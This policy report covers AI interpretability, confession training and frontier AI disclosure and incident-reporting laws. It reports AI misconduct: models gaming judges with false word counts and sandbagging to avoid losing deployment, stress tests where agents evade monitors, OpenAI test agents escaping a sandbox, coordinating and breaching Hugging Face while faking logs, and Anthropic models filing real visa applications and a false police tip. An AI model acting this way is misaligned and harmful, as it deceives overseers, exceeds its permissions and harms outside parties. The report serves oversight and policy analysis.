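Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models, but those models used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the concept layer. The company's comparison of smaller models with and without the layer is a better guide. Over a thousandfold range of computing power, the layer carried a small penalty that did not grow with scale. The company ran these tests on its own design, so independent researchers need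 to repeat them.

The larger limitation is that the concept layer comes after the main body of the transformer, just before the model chooses a word, so it shows which concepts favoured a word but not how the model arrived at those concepts. A model could work out a deceptive plan in its earlier layers while the concept scores showed only the topic of the sentence. About eight of the 33,732 labels concern alignment. The design could help a hospital find out why a summary mentions a particular drug, but there is little reason yet to expect it to expose a hidden aim.

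### Training a model to report on itself

Developers can also train a model to disclose its own rule-breaking without changing its design. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a separate report, called a confession, when asked for one after an answer. In the report, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything unclear. During training, a separate reward model scores the report only for honesty. Admitting to a trick raises the report's score without affecting the answer's score.

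The method relies on honesty being the easier way to earn the reward. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hard programming task on which a real solution has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance, so training favours the trick. When the model reports on its work, a lie might also fool the judge half the time, but a model that cheated can admit it and point to the evidence. If the judge accepts that admission more than half the time, training favours honesty.

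OpenAI tested the model on tasks that differed from its training and were designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of all responses, so the share of violations it failed to admit must be higher. That share would be about 9% if the model broke instructions in half of its responses, and 22% if it did so in a fifth of them. Most failures to admit a violation happened because the model was confused about the instructions or had not noticed its mistake.

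Another experiment used a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to write false word counts after its sentences, and the judge increasingly accepted answers that broke the rules. The same judge scored the confessions, yet the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures. This supports the theory, although a false word count is unusually easy to check.

A later test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, was less encouraging. The model appeared to confess less clearly after training than before. Barak and colleagues found that most of the unclear confessions were borderline cases, in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why. An overseer would need to know the reason, which was that a high score would have stopped the model's deployment.

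Confessions also work when the model writes no chain of thought, so they could remain useful if readable reasoning disappears. But they would not fully replace it. In OpenAI's monitorability tests, monitors that read confessions often did worse than monitors that read the reasoning, partly because many of the tests check what influenced an answer rather than whether the model broke a rule. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model may answer every question on the form truthfully without mentioning a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

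### Whether the honesty carries over

A model has less incentive to confess when the judge can't recognise the truth. Suppose a model has tampered with a result so subtly that the judge would notice only one time in 200, but one time in ten would misunderstand an honest account and mark it down. Training would then favour silence. Developers could plant cheats and reward the model for reporting them, but the model would still have to learn to report cheats the developers don't know about.

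Some evidence suggests that models can be trained to be more understandable. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports that models trained to admit simple factual mistakes became more likely to reveal hidden objectives. But those models had received their objectives in written instructions, and a model that picks up an objective through training may be unable to describe it.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) addresses that problem with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Researchers train one adapter across many models with planted behaviours, then test whether it can make other models describe their own behaviours. *Split Personality Training* (2026) also puts the honest reporter in an adapter. The adapter stays off while the main model works, so training the reporter can't change the model's ordinary behaviour.

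An admission can also be false. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B claimed four traits it had never been trained to have on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no planted flaw produced a specific and sinister-sounding confession. None of these models was trained with OpenAI's method, which may produce fewer false confessions, but an investigator would still need logs or other evidence to support a confession.

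Researchers also need controls before they credit honesty training with an improvement. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), training on ordinary chat data not designed to teach honesty also produced high honesty scores.

### Frontier models and narrower uses

Of these methods, confession training is the closest to being used in frontier models. It needs no new architecture, and OpenAI has tried it on one of its most capable models at the time, though with relatively little computing power and data. The judge doesn't need to know the right answers, so developers can add the method to their ordinary reinforcement learning. For now it is best suited to catching shortcuts that a model can recognise and describe. The case for relying on it more would be much stronger if outside testers planted violations that the judge could not detect, and the model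 reported most of them without inventing others.

Named concepts might also work at frontier scale, since the reported penalty is small. To establish that, an independent group would have to train two much larger models with the same data and computing power, one with the concept layer and one without, and show that the concepts reveal something important that the model's text does not. Weight-sparse models would have to improve far more. They would need to require only a few times the computing power of ordinary models, rather than hundreds of times, and their circuits would have to stay small on difficult tasks. Until then, they are mainly useful for research.

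For narrow, high-stakes decisions based on structured records, Rudin's argument still holds, and a developer should have to show that a simple model performs worse before using a black box. Concept-based classifiers are a reasonable option where the records are text. The obstacle is often commercial, because a company can't easily charge for each prediction from a model whose three rules anyone could copy. Rudin sees policy as the only solution.

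## What must developers disclose by law, and does disclosure help anyone understand the systems?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all require developers of the most capable AI models to disclose how they manage serious risks. None of these laws requires the models to be understandable or their reasoning to be readable. A developer could adopt latent reasoning and still comply, as long as it made the risk assessments it had promised and described the results honestly.

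The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring understandable systems in its rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Those systems must be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Developers of general-purpose models must document what a model can and can't do, which is possible without knowing how the model works.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has been in effect since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with a trillion parameters would pass the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in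 the previous year counts as large and has most of the duties under the law.

Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. A smaller company need only give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages and kinds of output, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

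Large developers must also publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including how they decide whether a capability is dangerous and how they protect a model's weights. One of the ten is the risk that a model used inside the company will get around the mechanisms meant to oversee it. No other part of SB 53 comes closer to addressing monitorability. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. If a new model is harder to monitor than the last, the developer has to tell the public only if it counts that change as part of such a risk under its own assessment method.

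New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's SB 53 closely, often word for word. But while California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law and write rules under it.

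Illinois added annual audits by independent third parties. Most of its SB 315 applies from January 2027, but large developers' frameworks and audits are not required until January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Two other California bills dealt with certifiers and auditors, but neither would have required a model to be understandable. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors.

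The EU's main threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' figure, and the EU's AI Office can designate smaller models too. Developers above the threshold must evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice gives the details. Its signatories commit to describing how they intend a model to behave, according to a policy brief by Alan Chan for GovAI, a research organisation. Outsiders can use such a description to notice when a model departs from its developer's intentions, but not to learn why.

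| Law | Who is covered | What they publish | What goes only to officials | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on those with revenue over $500 million | Risk framework; a report with each new model | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Attorney general; no routine audit | $1 million per violation |
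| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Same documents | Same reports | State financial regulator; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; audits for large developers only | Risk framework; a report with each new model | Incident reports; quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk | Independent auditor each year from 2028; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
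| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Developers of general-purpose models; main duties above 10²⁵ operations or by designation | Summary of training content; from signatories of the code, a risk framework, possibly shortened | Technical documentation; reports of serious incidents | EU AI Office; outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

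The Illinois penalties and the start date for its quarterly summaries come from Carahsoft's *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026), a vendor's summary of the law. A company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million in the EU, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The penalty clauses in California and New York apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a report, but those clauses set no fine for failing to publish one.

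Few models are above the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations so far. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of these laws, cites Epoch AI's May 2026 estimates of three models above the threshold and about fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. But computing power is a poor guide to how readable a model is. The state laws would miss a small model that did all its reasoning in latent form, while covering a much larger one that wrote all its reasoning down.

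### Who checks what the companies publish

California's approach goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, but SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that enforcement has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

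Staff who assess or manage these risks get whistleblower protection. A company can't punish them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law, and if one of them sues, the company may have to prove that it had other reasons for its actions. This could help with monitorability, because a researcher may know that the published account of a model's reasoning is too optimistic when nobody outside the company could. CSIS notes that the signed version of RAISE has no equivalent protection, although an earlier draft did.

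According to CSIS, California legislators added a requirement to hire third-party evaluators to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, and New York legislators dropped a similar one after fierce opposition. Both laws instead require large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, so "not at all" is a lawful answer. The EU code calls for outside evaluation, but it exempts companies whose model resembles one already considered safe enough, or that can't find suitable experts. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, says companies should not "grade their own homework". Industry thought even these provisions went beyond the Act.

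Illinois therefore changed more than its similar wording suggests. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification. An auditor checking a claim that staff review flagged sessions within a day can ask for the logs, which a reader of the published framework can't do. The audits start late partly because few people can do them yet. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the delay leaves roughly a year and a half to build the expertise.

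### Whether disclosure has informed anyone

SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws, and its supporters never claimed that it would make models understandable. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) reviewed it for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in *Trust but Verify*, a year after it passed. They describe a dilemma in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act early and may leave people exposed if they wait. The evidence from SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma. They call the law a critical first step, but want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that officials get enough information about serious incidents.

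Their review is mainly a guide to putting such laws into practice, so it is better evidence for the design of SB 53 than for any claim about results. They still consider basic questions open, including how detailed a framework should be. Little official evidence is available yet. California's first public summary of incident reports is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028, and Illinois' from January 2029.

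Opinion on the American right is more favorable to mandatory disclosure than one might expect. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* applies a harder test, the value of the information that the reports produce. By that standard, it's too early to call SB 53 a success.

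The evidence is better on what companies disclosed before the law took effect. Each year, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere score developers out of 100 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The average fell from 58 in the 2024 edition to about 40 in 2025. Some of that fall may reflect new questions and newly added companies, so it doesn't prove that the same firms became much more secretive. IBM scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, which suggests that disclosure depends on companies' choices as well as on technical difficulty. However, the index measures disclosure of facts about data, computing power and customers, and a company could disclose all of these without anyone understanding its model.

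*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* asks a question closer to the point. It proposes that developers give outsiders access to chains of thought and report four indicators:

- Naturalness, or whether the reasoning reads as ordinary language.
- Faithfulness, or whether it reflects how the model reached its answer.
- Detection, or how well monitors catch misbehaviour.
- Uplift, or how much reading the reasoning improves a monitor's performance.

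Uplift, the improvement in detection that comes from reading a model's reasoning, is easy to overlook because a monitor's overall detection score doesn't show it. Suppose a monitor that reads everything catches 90% of violations. If it would have caught 88% from the actions alone, the reasoning adds little, but if it would have caught only 50%, losing the reasoning would mean missing half of all violations.

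An audit in the same paper found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discloses the full set. Every indicator has been reported by at least one of the three, which weakens any claim that the information is impossible to produce. The gaps still prevent an outsider from comparing the companies, because one developer's score for naturalness can't be judged against another's for detection. Even where two companies report the same indicator, they may have used different tasks and monitors.

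Disclosure has helped specialists. Because OpenAI published its unfavourable results for GPT-6 Astra, outsiders could argue about whether architecture or training had made it harder to monitor. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers found gaps in three companies' internal oversight by reading the companies' own documents. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, cited by CSIS, found that only three of seven firms reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. These disclosures helped people understand a company's practices or how well its monitors work, but not why a model behaves as it does, and they would be of little use to someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

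### Proposals aimed at understanding itself

In September 2026, Redwood Research proposed that companies report on the properties that make a model readable, and that outside evaluators verify its opaque serial depth. The reports would cover all of a company's general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes that customers never see. A company that learns early that a promising design is unreadable can abandon it before spending much on it.

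A company could state its model's depth as a multiple of a named open-weight model's depth, such as "three times as deep as Gemma 3", which would be informative to outside scientists without revealing the design. Measuring depth would not reveal every danger. Agents might share stored activations, which could let them communicate in a form nobody can read while adding little to the depth. Redwood therefore also wants companies to disclose whether their agents exchange messages or keep shared memories in latent form.

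Another measure would compare what a model can do without writing any reasoning to what it can do overall. Redwood suggests calculating the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, once with written reasoning and once without. For example, if earlier models gained two points overall for every point they gained without written reasoning, the trend predicts that a new design that adds four points overall will add two without it. A gain of six points without written reasoning would mean that the design improves unwritten reasoning much more than usual, and would be a reason to examine it more closely.

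Companies would also run stress tests and let third parties see the unredacted results. In one kind of test, an agent does an ordinary task while secretly pursuing a harmful one, and monitors try to catch it. Testers first simply instruct the model to avoid detection, then refine the wording, then train the model to succeed covertly. Training matters because a model that recognised the test might otherwise do badly on purpose. Outside experts would run their own experiments and publish the results, perhaps every six months.

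The last part of the proposal is a published policy on trade-offs, in which a company would explain which architectures could seriously reduce monitorability, what evidence would convince it that a given design does not, and how it will weigh performance against readability. The company would also state roughly how much research computing and how many researchers it devotes to such designs. Such a policy could supply the figure missing from OpenAI's promise to limit losses of monitorability.

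The proposal lets a company publish a vague policy, or a clear one that accepts a large loss. An existing law, SB 53, could give the proposal some force, because it penalises large developers that don't follow their own frameworks. If legislators added monitorability to the ten subjects a framework must cover, a company would have to follow what it wrote, or change the text and publish its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 doesn't require a company to keep a promise made only in a system card.

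The case for going further rests on accountability. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI that people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that making systems more capable must not make them harder to scrutinise. They start from the incidents of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face and a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department.

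An AI agent's reasoning could help courts decide who is responsible for harm it causes. Suppose an agent working for an accounting firm breaks into a client's database. The firm may have told it to, the developer's training may have rewarded breaking in, or text on a malicious web page may have hijacked it. The log of actions could look the same in all three cases, but the agent's reasoning might show which instruction it was following. Without readable reasoning, each company can blame another, and the client may struggle to prove anything.

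A legislature could get around this by making the developer or the firm pay for whatever its agent does, whatever the reason, so that the client would need to prove only that the agent did it. This rule would compensate victims without making the model more readable, but it would help less in deciding who deserves punishment or what needs fixing. Readable reasoning can also mislead a court, since Astra sometimes gave plausible reasons for an answer that something else had influenced. A chain of thought is best treated as one piece of evidence and checked against the logs.

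### What disclosure costs

Most of the known burden is staff time. A guide for company lawyers on Mondaq recommends putting one executive in charge of compliance, with help from the development, policy, safety, personnel and legal departments. The company must also work out which employees the whistleblower rules protect and what counts as "discovering" an incident, since discovery starts a deadline but the law doesn't define it. The guide doesn't estimate the cost of this work.

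Compliance is a larger burden for a smaller company. Suppose it takes ten people who cost $300,000 a year each. The total of $3 million is 0.6% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, but 30% for one with revenue of $10 million. New York also charges large developers proportionate shares of the cost of running its law. If the office that runs the law cost $10 million a year and five companies split the bill evenly, each would pay $2 million, more than the maximum fine for a first violation.

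The revenue threshold is the main protection for smaller firms, and it works well, but it also means officials learn less about a small company with a dangerous model. When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones, or more so. SB 53 leaves the problem to future legislation, though it requires a state department to review the definitions every year.

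Developers could have much more work to do if laws differ from place to place. Reason Foundation points to a Michigan bill that would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, regardless of computing power. Five or ten more definitions like that would be a nuisance even for a rich company. So far the three states' laws are similar. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and published a single governance framework designed to fit all three laws. This suggests that a company of that size can bear the costs, though CSIS observes that the bills that succeeded were the modest ones that mirrored what industry already did. The Trump administration wants a light national law that would override the states' rules, which would end the duplication but might also eliminate the audits.

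Disclosure laws may be one reason Europeans wait longer for new models. Lidiard and colleagues at GovAI report that companies have sometimes released new models late in the EU and the United Kingdom, or not at all. Companies can have many reasons for this, so a late release is weak evidence against any particular duty to disclose.

### Secrets, security and copied reasoning

Useful disclosure can give away valuable information. A detailed account of an architecture could save a rival months of research, and a table of the attacks that a monitor misses would help an attacker. California and New York let companies make redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. This is a reasonable compromise, but under SB 53 nobody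 routinely compares the redacted and full versions, so a company could redact an embarrassing result and call it a trade secret. It would risk being caught, because an attorney general who sued later could ask for the original.

Confidential filing goes further. Developers send summaries of risks from internal use to a state office, where they are exempt from public-records requests, so officials can read them without rivals doing so. The public then has to trust that someone there understands them. In the Illinois audits and Redwood's interviews with employees, an independent person instead sees the evidence and publishes a conclusion.

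Raw chains of thought are the hardest case because a rival can send a model many thousands of problems, collect its written reasoning and train another model to imitate it. Final answers without the steps are less useful for this. Developers often show customers only a summary or nothing at all, partly for this reason and partly because they would be under pressure to tidy up any reasoning that customers could read. A law that forced companies to publish every chain of thought could therefore make the text less honest and do some harm to the companies, with little gain to the public.

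No serious proposal here depends on developers publishing their models' reasoning. Developers can instead report scores for naturalness, faithfulness, detection and uplift, and show the reasoning to outside testers who promise to keep it secret. Restrictions on that access, like the one OpenAI placed on AISI's choice of monitors, can make it much less useful.

### When paperwork replaces understanding

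Newsom also warned in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security". A published framework of a hundred pages could do the same. A company with such a document, a clean audit and no fines will look well governed even if its engineers can't explain why its best model falsifies data labels.

Independent audits reduce this risk only if auditors may ask whether a safeguard works. An auditor who only compares a company's conduct with its own framework can confirm, for example, that staff read thirty summaries of flagged sessions a week, as promised, but can't question the company's decision that thirty is enough. A company with low standards can pass such an audit more easily than one with high standards that it sometimes misses, which would encourage companies to promise less over time.

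Compulsory scores have a similar weakness. If regulators required a minimum legibility score, a developer could raise its score by training its models to write clear, orderly reasoning, even if that reasoning had no bearing on their answers. This is the strongest reason to prefer Redwood's stress tests, in which outsiders try to make a model hide things, over a score the company calculates itself.

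Auditors could also test whether a company's staff understand its models. They might pick an episode of odd behaviour from the company's logs, or plant a flaw in a copy of a model as researchers already do, and give the staff a week to explain the behaviour and predict when it will happen again. The auditors would know the right explanation for a planted flaw, and could at least check the prediction for a real episode. The test would take skilled people away from other work, and failing it once wouldn't prove that a model is unsafe. But a company could not pass just by having good documents, and none of the laws in the table requires such a test.

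## What do incident reports and reports on internal use add?

A system card describes a model that a company has decided to release, and most of its results come from tests the company planned. According to OpenAI, a research prototype that it never meant to release was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so no system card would have described that model. An incident report can cover such a model because it starts from something that went wrong, whether the model was in public use, in training or under test. A report on internal use covers models that a company already uses for its own work, and officials receive it at regular intervals even when nothing has gone wrong.

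Incidents also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic gave a model under evaluation a practice copy of a US government form to fill in. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, in May and August. The department processed none of them. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that nobody had hacked the model or told it to do this.

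In October three US agencies published voluntary guidance that covers such events. It defines a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions without instructions and compromises the controls its operator set up to limit the task or preserve human oversight. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker directed the agent, for example through hidden instructions on a web page. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. A single event may be a fluke, but many incidents and near misses together can show which controls keep failing and which safeguards catch the problem.

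### What triggers a report, and how soon

Under California's SB 53, every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. In AGORA's copy of the law, four kinds of event qualify:

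- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

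Only the clause on deception can apply before anyone suffers harm. The original bill was broader, but an amendment limited some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Signatories to the code of practice have two days to file an initial report on disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

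American securities rules require a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, so the deadline depends on the company's own judgement about its finances. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing only in October 2026. All 50 states also have laws on notifying people when a breach exposes certain personal data, but these laws would not cover an agent that broke out of a test without touching such data.

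According to a Reuters explainer on CNA, a Singaporean news site, no broad American rule requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour, new capabilities or deception that has caused no concrete harm. SB 53's deception clause covers a small part of this gap. The October guidance covers much more, but it is voluntary.

### Where the federal bills stand

Congress has not yet passed a reporting law, but PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Reporting Act was introduced on 25 June. Developers would have to report dangerous activity to the Department of Commerce within seven days of discovering it, and the department would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious cases within 48 hours. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial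 intelligence*, developers would have to report attempts by an AI system to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, even if no harm resulted.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, combines incident reports with reviews by independent organisations. Its backers want it to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Representative Jay Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible vote in December. Three senators from both parties were negotiating a separate safety bill in September, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse). OpenAI has also asked Congress to require incident reporting, among other rules, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

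The AI Incident Reporting Act had stalled by November, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting could win large majorities in both parties, though he is less sure of this than of some other measures. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

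The White House has meanwhile demanded incident reports without legislation. In October its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and called this a national security duty. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays reporting by Axios, found no mention of how the government would check compliance or punish companies that don't report. The accord that six technology companies signed with the president in September sets no reporting deadlines and doesn't require them to notify regulators.

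### The Hugging Face breach

Agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that this was days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered its role the next day, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI disclosed its involvement publicly on 21 July.

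OpenAI made that announcement a day after it identified the cause, so a 15-day deadline would have made no difference. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI staff had seen warnings much earlier. The table shows when a report on each warning would have been due if a rule had covered it and the deadline had started the day staff saw it.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff saw | Due within 7 days | Due within 15 days |
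|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission | 2 June | 10 June |
| 27 June | A security alert, which staff traced to agents in a hacking evaluation | 4 July | 12 July |
| 5 July | Signs that a shared internal service had an unauthorised administrator | 12 July | 20 July |

A report on the May events would have reached officials at least a month before the break-in, while one on the July alert would have arrived during or after it. The seven-day rule in the federal bill might have covered all three, because the agents were evading controls. But the Department of Commerce would first have to decide which models the law covers, and its list might not have included an unreleased prototype.

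A report alone would not have stopped the agents, because OpenAI's on-call staff knew more on 27 June than any official would have, and they advised that the evaluation could continue. The stronger argument for a report is that somebody would have had to explain the events to people outside that team. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate in early July how significant the agents' communication was.

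According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, California officials told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. KQED attributes this partly to the law's exclusion for evaluations, but that exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability. Mission Local also reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception. The larger obstacle is that deception is reportable only if it shows increased catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. Removing the exclusion would therefore achieve little unless legislators also broadened that definition. The state's attorney general has opened an investigation anyway.

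### What the agents' reasoning showed

Investigators could explain much of the agents' conduct because the agents reasoned in words. On 12 May, for example, one agent needed a file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have it, and left a note reading "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, a second agent searched Hugging Face's website because it reasoned that its test might have come from there, a reason that a network log of the search would not have shown.

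This reasoning also helped establish motive. The agents thought Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test, so the attack was an attempt to complete a task rather than a theft for an outside criminal. A company would fix those two problems differently. Because the messages were in ordinary language, investigators could follow how cooperation spread until about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. If the agents had exchanged stored activations instead, the records might have been almost useless.

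Outsiders saw only part of this evidence. At OpenAI's request, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research wrote a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period they could examine as 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local gives it as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude the events of May. The reviewers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of its security failures or how well it investigated and responded. They could therefore explain how the agents worked together, but not whether the company should have stopped them in May.

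A duty to allow an independent investigation would probably have made more difference than a shorter deadline. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends such investigations for serious incidents and near misses, including those during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends rules on which data a developer must preserve. OpenAI notified the European authorities about the breach, but the EU's rules don't require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with others.

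### Delays in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases

In the Medicare portal case, the events date from June and the notice from 10 September, so those affected waited at least ten weeks for a warning. SB 53 would not necessarily have shortened that delay, because improper use of a government website doesn't by itself meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

If the developer had discovered the problem in June, a broader law with the same 15-day limit would have required a report by mid-July, and the seven-day federal proposal would have required one by 7 July at the latest. Both deadlines run from discovery, so a developer that found the problem in early September could have met either one with a notice sent on 10 September.

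In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October, and that the police criticised the delay. Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, so a faster reporting deadline would have saved days at most. To shorten the time before detection, legislators would have to require companies to monitor agents that can reach outside systems. They could also require each report to give the dates of both the event and its discovery, which would expose slow detection.

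### Reports on models used inside the company

Large developers must send California summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and communicate in writing. They file these summaries through the same confidential portal as incident reports, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The law doesn't specify what developers have to measure.

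California could have learned of May's message board from a summary covering April to June, but only if OpenAI had considered the board relevant to catastrophic risk. The public would not have heard about it, because the state's annual report covers incidents, not these summaries. Legislators removed an earlier requirement to publish the assessments.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published in March 2026, proposes 14 metrics that could make such reports more informative. The researchers are concerned with the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight a company's AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation produces more work to review, and it can widen the gap further if staff lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. But it can narrow the gap if people use the time they save to check more work.

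One metric is the capital share of research spending, the percentage that goes on computing. If a company spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff and other research costs, the share is 75%. If those figures later become $13.5 billion and $1.5 billion, the share rises to 90%. A rise like this could mean AI systems are replacing researchers, but it could also mean the company has started a larger training run. Officials would need other evidence to tell which, such as how researchers spend their time.

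Another metric compares defect rates in AI-generated work at different levels of oversight. Suppose a company later finds faults in 20 of 1,000 code changes that a person reviewed and in 60 of 1,000 that only software checked. Human review appears to help. If the figure for reviewed code then rises to 55, either the reviewers are missing more errors or the agents are making more. Companies also tend to give risky changes more review, so a fair comparison needs changes of similar difficulty. The researchers expect this metric to take the most effort of those they recommend for tracking oversight.

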